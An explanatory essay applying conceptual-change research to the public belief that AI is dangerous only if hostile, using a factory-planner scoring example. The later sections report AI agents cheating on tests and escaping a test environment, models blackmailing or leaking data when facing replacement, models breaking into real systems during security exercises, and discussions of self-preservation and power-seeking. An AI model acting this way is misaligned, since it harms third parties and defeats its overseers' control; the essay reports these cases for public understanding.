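# Correcting Public Misconceptions about AI Risk with Conceptual-Change Research

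## Misconceptions and what it takes to change them

Conceptual-change research is the study of how people replace or rebuild ideas they already hold, rather than how they learn facts they lack. It took shape in science education in the late 1970s, when researchers began listening closely to students and found that many came to lessons with their own explanations and often left with the same ones. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (Chi, 2013) puts the number of publications on such ideas and attempts to change them at more than 8,000 by 2008. That literature concerns school and college science, so applying it to what people believe about artificial intelligence is an inference.

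Many researchers who worry about advanced AI expect harm to come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Such a system could do damage without being conscious or malicious. Experts disagree about how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe, and a person's estimate of that likelihood does not show whether they understand how misalignment could cause harm.

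Two listeners at a public talk on AI risk can disagree about the danger while both assuming that a machine does serious harm only if it is hostile. One says that a computer can't hate us, so it can't be dangerous. The other is frightened that it will turn on us, as in the films. Telling the frightened listener that computers have no feelings may well calm him, but it leaves the shared assumption in place, and he now dismisses the danger for the same reason the first listener does.

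### A gap, a false belief and a misconception

Some errors are easy to fix. *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (Chi, 2008) gives the example of a student who does not know that the heart has four chambers. She is missing a fact, and telling her supplies it. Another student has a false belief, that all blood vessels have valves, when only veins do. This belief conflicts with the facts at a single point, and a sentence can often correct it. Chi reports that twelve eighth-graders held 31 stable false beliefs of this kind about the circulation, and that they corrected 71 percent of them when the text they read contradicted the belief directly. The sample was small, but the result is unsurprising.

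A misconception is a belief that conflicts with the best-supported account and that a person uses to explain or predict things. In *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) define it by its symptom, a systematic pattern of errors. They describe pupils who compare decimals by ignoring the decimal points. These pupils correctly answer that 3.671 is larger than 3.4, but the same rule would make 3.15 larger than 3.4. So a right answer can hide a misconception. This may be true of the listener who is reassured because a computer can't hate anyone. She may well be right about that, but she is wrong about what follows from it.

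*A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) introduces the field with its best-known example, a physics problem about a ball tossed straight up. To a physicist, the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand is gravity, which slows the ball, stops it at the top and speeds it up on the way down. Many students think the hand also gives the ball an upward force, which fades until it balances gravity at the peak and then becomes weaker than gravity, so the ball falls. This explanation is wrong but coherent, and students who believe it make similar mistakes about pendulums, flipped coins and orbiting rockets. An instructor who only explains gravity again, more clearly, does not address their belief in the upward force.

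Extra facts may not help either. About half the students in Chi's studies of the circulation believed that blood travels in a single loop, picking up oxygen in the heart, going round the body and returning. In reality, the heart first sends blood to the lungs for oxygen, and a second loop serves the rest of the body. The 22 students who believed in a single loop held anywhere from 5 to 35 correct beliefs about the circulation. When such a student reads that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, she can accept this and still believe in a single loop, because she can assume the blood is delivering oxygen to the lungs as it does everywhere else.

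Something similar could easily happen with AI. A frightened listener who hears that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their developers never intended can take this as evidence of a coming rebellion. He has then learned something true but still believes that the machines are hostile. Whether his remark about the films is a false belief or a misconception depends on how much he relies on it to reason about AI. One remark isn't enough to tell, so someone would have to ask him about cases he has not seen in a film.

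### Four accounts of why ideas resist

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, modelled the learner on the scientist. Drawing on philosophers of science, chiefly Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, they argued that people give up a central idea only under four conditions. They must be dissatisfied with the old idea because it has left them with puzzles it cannot solve. They must find the new idea intelligible, which means they can form a coherent picture of it, not just recite it. It must seem plausible, meaning that it could solve the old puzzles and fits their other beliefs. And it should be fruitful, raising questions that the old idea did not.

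Their interviews with physics students show how hard it is to make people dissatisfied with a belief they already hold. One student believed firmly in absolute time. When the interviewer pressed her on a problem in which special relativity makes two clocks disagree, she compared the readings to potential energy, whose zero point is a matter of definition, and kept her belief. Posner and colleagues list four ways people keep a belief despite a conflicting finding. People can reject the theory behind the observation, dismiss the finding as irrelevant, keep it separate from their beliefs about the real world, or reinterpret it until it fits. Posner and colleagues expected genuine change to be gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes". They also said they had not tested their advice to teachers.

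Vosniadou (2019), in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*, argues that before any science lesson, children build a framework theory, a loose but fairly coherent set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and what causes what. Infants already distinguish things that start moving by themselves from things that do not, and this distinction later helps children decide what an unfamiliar object is like, including whether it has intentions. *Capturing and modeling the process of conceptual change* (1994), an earlier statement of the view, describes such assumptions as constraints on how people interpret their own observations and what their culture tells them.

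On this account, many misconceptions are hybrids that learners form by joining new information to an incompatible framework. A child who hears that the earth is round may conclude that it is round and flat, like a pancake. Vosniadou calls a hybrid "synthetic" if the learner has taken some care to make the parts fit, and "fragmented" if not. An example of a fragmented hybrid is a child's explanation that night comes because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves. Teachers should therefore present information in an order that learners can absorb, and use conflicting evidence mainly to make learners notice their own assumptions.

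Chi argues that the most stubborn misconceptions come from putting a concept in the wrong category. Students treat heat as a substance, for example, so they say that coldness flows out of ice into water. Telling them that ice contains no coldness helps little, because they will wonder what it does contain. They still think of heat as something an object can contain, when it is actually a process. Chi describes a 1988 experiment by Law and Ogborne in which students wrote their ideas about motion as rules in a computer program and then ran it. One student expected the program to give gravity as the cause of a falling apple's motion. When it didn't, she revised the rule, then revised it again. She was willing to change her mind, but every revision kept the assumption that all motion needs something to supply a force, and the program kept failing.

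Chi's remedy is a category shift, in which the learner moves the idea to a different basic category. This can be easy when the learner already has the right category. Most children accept that a whale is a mammal when told, because they already know what mammals are. The learner also has to realise that she put the idea in the wrong category. If she lacks the right one, the teacher has to build it first. Chi's example contrasts aeroplanes that fly in a V because the lead pilot tells the others where to go with geese that end up in a V because each one seeks the air that is easiest to fly through. Many people have no ready category for orderly patterns that form without anyone directing them, as the geese's does.

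In diSessa's view, people's everyday understanding of physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, so there is often no wrong theory to overthrow. He calls these intuitions phenomenological primitives, or p-prims, and the general view knowledge in pieces. Different situations call up different p-prims. One is the sense that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. A teacher who holds this view looks for parts of a student's answer worth keeping. In the two-force story of the tossed ball, for example, the balance that students see at the peak is a rough version of conservation of energy, and the upward "force" is what physicists call momentum. Because there are so many pieces, diSessa considers it implausible to confront and replace each wrong one, even if doing so were desirable.

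### Coherent theory or loose pieces

These accounts agree that learners already have ideas about a subject before they are taught it, but disagree about how well organised those ideas are. Özdemir and Clark (2007), in *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, call the two camps knowledge-as-theory and knowledge-as-elements. Posner and colleagues belong to the first camp and diSessa to the second. Vosniadou is closer to the first, but she denies that a child's framework has the consistency of a scientific theory.

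The dispute has had an unusually direct test. Ioannides and Vosniadou asked 105 Greek students, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about force. Almost 90 percent of them consistently used one of a handful of meanings of "force". diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, closely followed the same design in the United States and failed to confirm that consistency. They also describe an earlier experiment by Ranney, who asked people to predict the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. The two cases are physically the same, but only 20 percent of people gave matching predictions. Among answers from people who had called the situations fundamentally similar, only 31 percent matched.

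Later studies did not show either camp to be right. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) reviews a series that asked students in several countries much the same questions. Turkish students' results fell between those of Greek and American students, but closer to the Americans'. The way researchers scored the answers does not seem to explain the gap. Language may contribute, because the everyday Greek word for force is closer to the physicist's meaning than the English word is. Clark and colleagues then compared two cities in Turkey, which has a highly standardised school system, and found no difference between them, although students did differ by age and academic major. This is indirect evidence that schooling contributes to the variation elsewhere.

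The two camps have moved closer together, and both now expect some coherence and some fragmentation. Sinatra and Broughton (2011), in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, suggest that the camps may have been describing knowledge at different grain sizes, and that most people probably have some of each, depending on the topic. This seems sensible, and it means researchers can't infer from studies of force how coherent people's ideas about dangerous machines are. They would have to measure it.

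### What each account implies about the hostile machine

None of these works is about AI, so their consequences for the two listeners are derivations and not findings.

Posner and colleagues would expect a listener to keep believing that an AI must be malicious to be dangerous, because that belief has never failed her. The teacher should therefore present a case that it can't explain. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software is scored on average waiting time. It leaves the sickest patients waiting, without any malice, because taking quick cases first lowers the average. The listener could still keep her belief by calling this a bug rather than an example of dangerous AI, or by deciding that the software did in a sense turn against the patients. So the teacher has to explain why the case counts, and then offer a replacement idea that she can picture. A system can do harm through indifference,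 by giving people's welfare no weight while it pursues something else. This idea is worth adopting if it helps her understand the next case.

Vosniadou's work would lead us to expect people to blend what they are told about AI with what they already believe. A machine that talks and acts unprompted looks like the kind of thing that has intentions, so a listener who learns that AI systems pursue goals may take "goal" to mean "wish". He might then say that the machine will come to hate us because we stand in the way of its goal. This synthetic conception is coherent, but it is wrong about the hatred. The remedy is to teach in steps, explaining what a goal is in a machine before saying anything about danger.

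If Chi is right, the correction a listener needs depends on the kind of mistake she has made. She may be right to consider the AI's motive but wrong to believe it is hostile rather than indifferent, and then contradicting her could be enough. Or she may have categorized harm by machines as a deed, which needs a culprit with feelings. If that listener is told that the AI is not angry, she may ask whether it is jealous or afraid. She needs to hear that feelings are not the cause, and she needs another category for the case. It is an open question how many people already have a category for things that steer towards a result without caring about anyone.

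diSessa would probably point out that both listeners know plenty about harm without hatred. They know about careless drivers and about rules that nobody thought through. Films call up the idea of an enemy, while a story about scheduling software calls up something else. The teaching that follows from this is longer and less dramatic, with many cases of different kinds, so that the listener learns to bring the useful intuition to situations that now trigger the hostile one.

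The two camps' advice does differ here. If the premise belongs to a coherent theory, one well-chosen argument might overturn much of that theory at once, but if it is one fragment among many, correcting the listener's ideas about robots may not change their ideas about chatbots. A researcher could test this by asking the same person what would make a humanoid robot, a chatbot and the scheduling software dangerous. Someone with a coherent theory should name hostility for all three, while someone with loose pieces should name it for the robot but perhaps not for the software. In the meantime, a teacher can do what both camps support and get people to talk through their reasoning before correcting it.

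### How to tell whether teaching worked

Claims about teaching depend on before-and-after tests, random assignment and a control group. Imagine that 200 adults take a ten-question quiz on how an AI system could cause harm, and score 5 on average. A researcher randomly assigns half of them to read a text explaining that an AI system can cause harm without being hostile. The other half, the control group, read a text of the same length on the history of computing. When everyone retakes the quiz, the first group's average rises to 7. The control group's average rises to 6, perhaps because taking the first quiz made them think about the topic. Only the one-point difference between the groups counts as the effect of the explanation.

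Whether one point is a lot depends on how widely scores vary. An effect size, which researchers often write as *g*, expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If the standard deviation in this quiz is 2 points, then *g* = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5. With scores on an ordinary bell curve, the average reader of the explanation would then do better than about 69 percent of the control group. (The full formula for *g* also includes a slight correction for small samples.)

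A delayed test repeats the quiz later. If the averages a month later are 6.4 and 6.0, the effect size has fallen to 0.2 and most of the apparent learning is gone. Posner and colleagues met a student who could repeat an explanation of the clock problem without hesitation but gave no sign of having compared it with her own earlier attempt. She might well have passed a quiz straight after the lesson.

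What the control group does also matters. In *Effectiveness of holistic mental model confrontation in driving conceptual change*, Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi studied college students who thought blood circulates in a single loop. One group compared a diagram of that model with a diagram of the correct one, while the other explained the correct diagram to themselves. The comparison group was more likely to end up with the correct model. Since both groups had studied the correct diagram, the result favours the comparison itself. A control group that read an unrelated text could not have shown this, and would have been easy to outperform. According to diSessa, almost every reported intervention based on conceptual-change ideas works, and none has proved unquestionably superior to the rest.

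## Harm from indifference and harm from malice

Before researchers can test whether people have given up a misconception about AI, someone has to write down what those people should believe instead. In this case, they should believe that an AI system can do serious harm through indifference alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes much the same worry in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He worries that programmers will get what they programmed, which may differ from what they wanted. He is not worried that AIs will start to resent people.

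Four premises lead to this conclusion:

1. The system picks actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. The goal omits things that people value.
3. Some of the plans that serve the goal well also damage those things.
4. A more capable system has more plans to choose from.

If all of this is true of a system, it will sometimes choose a harmful plan simply because it works. The argument contains no claims about feelings, how often this will happen, or how bad the damage will be.

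### A planner with three plans

Imagine a program that plans production at a factory. Each plan yields some output and does some harm to the people who live nearby, and the program gives each plan a score:

score = output − *w* × harm

The number *w* is the weight the program puts on harm. If *w* is positive, harm counts against a plan. If it is zero, harm makes no difference, which is indifference. If it is negative, harm counts in a plan's favour, which is malice. The program chooses among three plans. Plan A has an output of 100 and does no harm, plan B has an output of 110 and does 5 units of harm, and plan C has an output of 90 and does 20 units of harm.

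| Weight on harm | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care (*w* = 3) | 100 | 95 | 30 | A |
| Weak care (*w* = 1) | 100 | 105 | 70 | B |
| Indifference (*w* = 0) | 100 | 110 | 90 | B |
| Malice (*w* = −2) | 100 | 120 | 130 | C |

The indifferent planner picks B because B produces the most. It would never pick C, which does a great deal of harm and produces the least. The malicious planner picks C, giving up 20 points of output compared with B to do 15 more units of harm. Unlike malice, indifference leads to harm only where harm serves the goal.

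Indifference can be as harmful as malice. If plan B did 500 units of harm instead of 5, the indifferent planner would still choose it, because the amount of harm plays no part in its choice.

People may find the weak care row surprising. This planner counts harm but still picks B, because 10 extra points of output outweigh 5 units of harm at that weight. It would prefer A only if *w* were above 2. So developers have to give a system enough concern for people to outweigh whatever it would gain by harming them.

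An observer also cannot always infer the weight from the choice. A mildly malicious planner, with *w* = −1, gives the plans scores of 100, 115 and 110 and picks B, like the indifferent and weakly caring planners. To distinguish the malicious planner from the other two, the observer would need a case in which doing harm reduces output.

Indifference is easier to deter than malice, as long as the regulator finds out about the harm. Suppose a regulator charges the factory the same fine for either harmful plan. The indifferent planner switches to A once the fine exceeds 10 points, while the malicious planner (*w* = −2) stays with C until the fine exceeds 30. But only the fine lowers the indifferent planner's score, so hiding the harm works just as well for it as avoiding the harm.

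The example also shows why capability matters. Suppose an early version of the indifferent planner can find only plans A and C. It picks A, so it looks as safe as a planner that gives weight to harm. Then an upgrade lets it find B, and it does harm, although its weight on harm was zero all along. In an extreme version from Yudkowsky, developers show an AI examples of smiling people, labeled as good outcomes. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. When it becomes capable enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

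An upgrade could equally let the indifferent planner find a plan D with an output of 120 and no harm, and the planner would choose it. Greater capability therefore doesn't always lead to more harm, but it does make past good behaviour weaker evidence of what the system will do next.

### Do real systems choose by their goals?

The arithmetic holds for any planner that works as described, but AI systems may not work that way, and critics have challenged most of the premises.

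In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however engineers built it. He expects powerful systems to fit this definition more closely over time, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep moving from one city to the next, and other people can take money from him at every step. An AI that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is less sure, pointing out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never meets anyone able to exploit it.

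Existing systems fit the description only partly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models, the systems behind chatbots, use their abilities towards a goal they are given, and found that most did not use them fully. For example, they were reasonably good at estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one. The paper is from April 2025, and its finding may already be out of date. In security exercises that Anthropic later investigated, its models worked on a single problem for between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

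Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot that resists being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the program's search space. The program only compares positions on a board, so it can't choose a plan that protects its electricity supply. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it limits Omohundro's argument to systems whose plans extend into the world people live in, such as an AI agent that can browse the internet, run code and send messages.

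### Would the goal leave people out?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly without that understanding. So there is no guarantee that a machine will become kind as it becomes more intelligent, though people commonly hope it will.

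The thesis is about what is possible, though people often mistake it for a prediction. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He separately predicts that it would probably be easier to build an AI that only calculates decimals of pi than one with human values. Some sceptics accept the possibility. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

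*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to language models. These models learn from human writing, which carries people's values along with their knowledge, and developers select answers that satisfy users, which generally have to be both correct and decent. On this view, a model asked to make paperclips would not take over a steel mill, because it chooses steps that look plausible to it, and in human writing, people do not make paperclips that way.

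This is a good reason to doubt that today's models put exactly zero weight on harm, though it doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that a clever and uncaring machine could exist. Safety then depends on whether the weight is high enough, including in situations that few people have written about. The appeal to plausible steps is also less reassuring than it sounds, because breaking into a computer is a very plausible step in a hacking exercise.

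### Why would effective plans do damage?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a general reason in his short essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that when the outcome of a plan depends on *n* variables and the system's goal includes only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In the factory, the variables might be output, noise, smoke and the temperature of the river, with a goal that includes only output. If a little more noise allows a little more output, the planner will keep increasing the noise until doing so no longer raises output.

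*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this is not obviously true in every case. It is likely when the system maximises some quantity and so pushes it outside the normal range, but it might not be when the system only has to reach an ordinary value. For example, there is less reason to heat the river when a factory must produce 100 crates than when it must produce as many as it can.

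Modest goals may not be a complete solution. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be a little more certain, then build better instruments and count once more. Each check adds less certainty, but if the AI has nothing better to do and there is no penalty for using resources, it never has a reason to stop. The example depends heavily on these assumptions, because even a small penalty for each extra check would end the process.

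Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that puts no value on its own survival may still act to survive, because it can't finish its work otherwise. People get hurt if they are in the way or own something the agent can use.

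In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) had called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Teachers should be careful with even the original statements of the argument, because these can encourage the misconception. In his talk, Omohundro said that a badly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", a memorable line that leaves listeners with the wrong lesson if they remember the sociopath.

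Researchers disagree about how strong the convergence is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the idea using decision theory and found some truth in it. But he also found that one often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing something about its final goal, which limits what the thesis predicts. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, arguing that none of the leading defences supports a version of the thesis strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Bostrom himself accepted that an agent with strong competitors, or without easy ways to gather resources, might not find gathering them worth the effort.

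These are serious objections to the claim that catastrophe is likely, but much weaker objections to the claim that indifference can cause harm. The factory planner chose plan B without seeking power over anyone.

Some evidence now also comes from working systems. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an incident at OpenAI during tests that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. More than 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate ways of cheating, and hundreds broke out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had put considerable effort into getting better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. This behaviour is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, though it is one incident and the agents' aim was to pass a test.

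### Where the slogan fails

People who explain this argument often shorten it to "indifference, not malice". The slogan is helpful, but some well-documented cases don't fit it.

The easiest case comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), in which the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. When a model faced replacement, or when the company's plans conflicted with the goal in its instructions, it sometimes blackmailed someone or leaked confidential information. The harm was a means to an end, as in plan B. But some models wrote in their reasoning that the act was unethical and went ahead, which looks more like caring too little than like indifference. Anthropic had also designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to succeed.

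A harder case involves real victims. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

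Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. It described two faults, which were recklessness, a readiness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers re-ran it from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the network was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

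The factory planner can fail in this way too. With *w* = 3 it rejects plan B, because 5 units of harm subtract 15 points and the extra output adds only 10. If it wrongly estimates the harm at 3 units, B scores 101 and the planner chooses it. A planner that gives harm a large weight can therefore still cause harm by underestimating it. If the planner also tends to underestimate harm most when a plan is attractive, the error will occur in the cases where it can change the planner's choice.

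It is hard to say how much of the models' behaviour came from not caring about harm and how much from not recognising it. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every one of those runs, the model had stated, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

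In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to inferring malice from hostile text that a model writes.

Models do write hostile things. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice, even when the questions had nothing to do with code. In a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a kind of villainous character. The model gave more malicious answers when they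 strengthened the most important of these patterns, and fewer when they weakened it.

Whether this is malice depends on what the model would do when harming people interferes with its other goals. Writing a hostile sentence in reply to a question involves no such tradeoff, so it doesn't show that the model would choose plan C. The hostility may be closer to a role the model learned from human writing. But a system that plays a villain while it controls real equipment could hurt people as badly as a malicious one.

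So the slogan is too strong. AI models can cause harm without malice, but that doesn't mean they never show it. The difference matters for teaching, because a listener who has learned that AI is never hostile will sooner or later read about a model that threatened someone, and may then decide that the films were right after all. Such a story wouldn't contradict the lesson that AI can be dangerous without being hostile.

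### Who may call a belief a misconception?

Experts disagree about AI, so it isn't obvious which account of it is best supported. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

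Neither view had a clear majority. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge. But 77 percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters reflect correlations among answers, so an individual expert can hold a mixture of the two views. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

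Many respondents did not know the argument well. According to the survey's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16 percent or so knew a little about it.

There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short text to read, in some cases an excerpt from Russell's essay, and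 found no clear effect on their opinions, though one short reading is a limited test.

The experts disagreed about what the misconceptions are. When Field asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly, and another named the idea that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans. A third complained of people who expect AI to become conscious and try to eliminate humanity, as in the films.

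It would therefore be wrong to mark someone down for believing that future AIs will be tools, or that catastrophe is unlikely, since many experts believe the same. But one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that a machine can do serious harm only if it is hostile, and anyone can check the factory planner's arithmetic without relying on an expert. People who hold the "controllable tool" view can accept this example too, because a tool can also damage things that its designers forgot to mention. Experts on both sides would probably reject the belief, but this is an inference, because Field did not ask about it directly. Caplan's answer to Yudkowsky suggests that at least one prominent sceptic would reject it.

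## Why people see intention behind harm

A listener can imagine a hostile machine without ever having seen a film about robots. When something causes harm, people ask who did it and why, and they answer using the same habits they use every day to explain one another's behaviour. Three ideas from psychology and philosophy describe these habits. They are easy to confuse, and one of them does not necessarily involve a mistake.

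Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human, as when someone says that her printer hates her. The intentionality bias is a proposed tendency to take an act as deliberate before considering other explanations. The main experiments on it concern things people do, such as breaking a vase, so applying it to AI is an inference. The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals because this is the most effective way to predict what it will do (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

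For example, someone who treats the indifferent factory planner as wanting output will correctly predict that it picks plan B, whether or not it really wants anything, but someone who thinks it resents the neighbours will wrongly expect plan C.

### Minds in moving shapes

People readily describe moving shapes as if they had motives and feelings. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of triangles and a circle moving about. Viewers described a social scene, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The shapes had no faces or voices, so movement alone was enough to prompt these descriptions. The experiment does not show whether viewers believed what they said, since a person can call a triangle frightened without believing that it feels fear.

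Freire and colleagues summarise an evolutionary explanation from Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion. Failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one does little harm, so people who saw too many agents would have survived better than people who saw too few. This is plausible but hard to test. It also doesn't explain why people would imagine malice, since a hungry predator isn't malicious.

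*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, describes three factors that raise or lower anthropomorphism. The first is the knowledge people draw on. They know more about human beings than about anything else, so they use that knowledge when a thing resembles a person, and use it less when they have more relevant knowledge. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which is stronger when a thing behaves unexpectedly. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to treat an object as a companion.

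The theory is older than today's AI systems, so applying it to them is an inference. A chatbot brings human beings to mind because it talks. Freire and colleagues argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer, and note that users read understanding into ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. People can also turn to a chatbot for company at any hour. Their wish to predict what it will do probably matters less, at least until it does something strange, such as threatening someone.

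An autonomous agent that spends a night rewriting a company's software may hardly talk to anyone, and few people would turn to it for companionship. But its work is long and hard to follow, and an employee who discovers in the morning that it has deleted the customer database will badly want to know why. If the theory is right, people should tend to attribute feelings to the chatbot and motives to the agent, especially after something has gone wrong. A lesson that computers don't have feelings would then do little for someone worried about agents.

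Culture may matter as well. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues on how people interpret scenes of humans with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs (for example, that objects or places can have a spirit) were more willing to attribute thinking to robots, but no more willing to attribute emotion. Among Western participants, stronger animistic beliefs were linked to attributing emotion but not thinking. A lesson designed for one audience may therefore address a belief that another audience doesn't hold.

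None of the three factors makes the imagined mind hostile. Before people who believe something has a mind conclude that it meant to hurt them, they also have to judge what it did.

### Is "on purpose" the default?

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge every action to be intentional unless further thought overrides that judgment. If so, people in a hurry should see intention more often. She asked participants whether the person in sentences such as "He set the house on fire" acted on purpose or by accident. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, reports that one group had 2.4 seconds for each sentence and the other had 5. For acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the other group.

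Rosset ran two more studies. In one, people described the same events in their own words, without being reminded that these could be accidents, and more often interpreted them as intentional. In the other, some people judged whether acts described in sentences were intentional, while others judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts, which Rosset took as a sign that they had thought harder about those sentences.

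The difference of 7 percentage points fits her theory, but the overall rates support it less strongly. Even in a hurry, people chose "by accident" for typical accidents almost four times out of five. A defender of the theory could reply that 2.4 seconds is long enough for most people to correct their first answer.

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) repeated the timed test in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* and reached the opposite conclusion. Hurried participants were no more likely to see ambiguous acts as intentional. People also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts, which doesn't fit well with the idea that judging an act accidental takes an extra step. Eisenkoeck considers this only a partial failure to replicate, because the expected difference appeared when the researchers pooled all the ambiguous sentences, and because their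 sample was smaller than Rosset's.

Eisenkoeck's own replication, with 294 people, found the effect. The hurried group called 32 percent of typical accidents intentional, compared with 27 percent in the other group. However, hurried people also made more mistakes about plainly deliberate acts, such as baking a cake, calling 91 percent of them intentional, compared with 96 percent in the other group. Haste moved the averages for all four kinds of sentence towards 50 percent, as would happen if some people were clicking at random. Eisenkoeck then excluded everyone who had got more than one of the unambiguous sentences wrong. The gap for typical accidents remained, at 28 percent against 23, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. But her other tests did not support Rosset's theory. For example, the theory predicts that people with less spare mental capacity will see more intention,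 and she did not find this.

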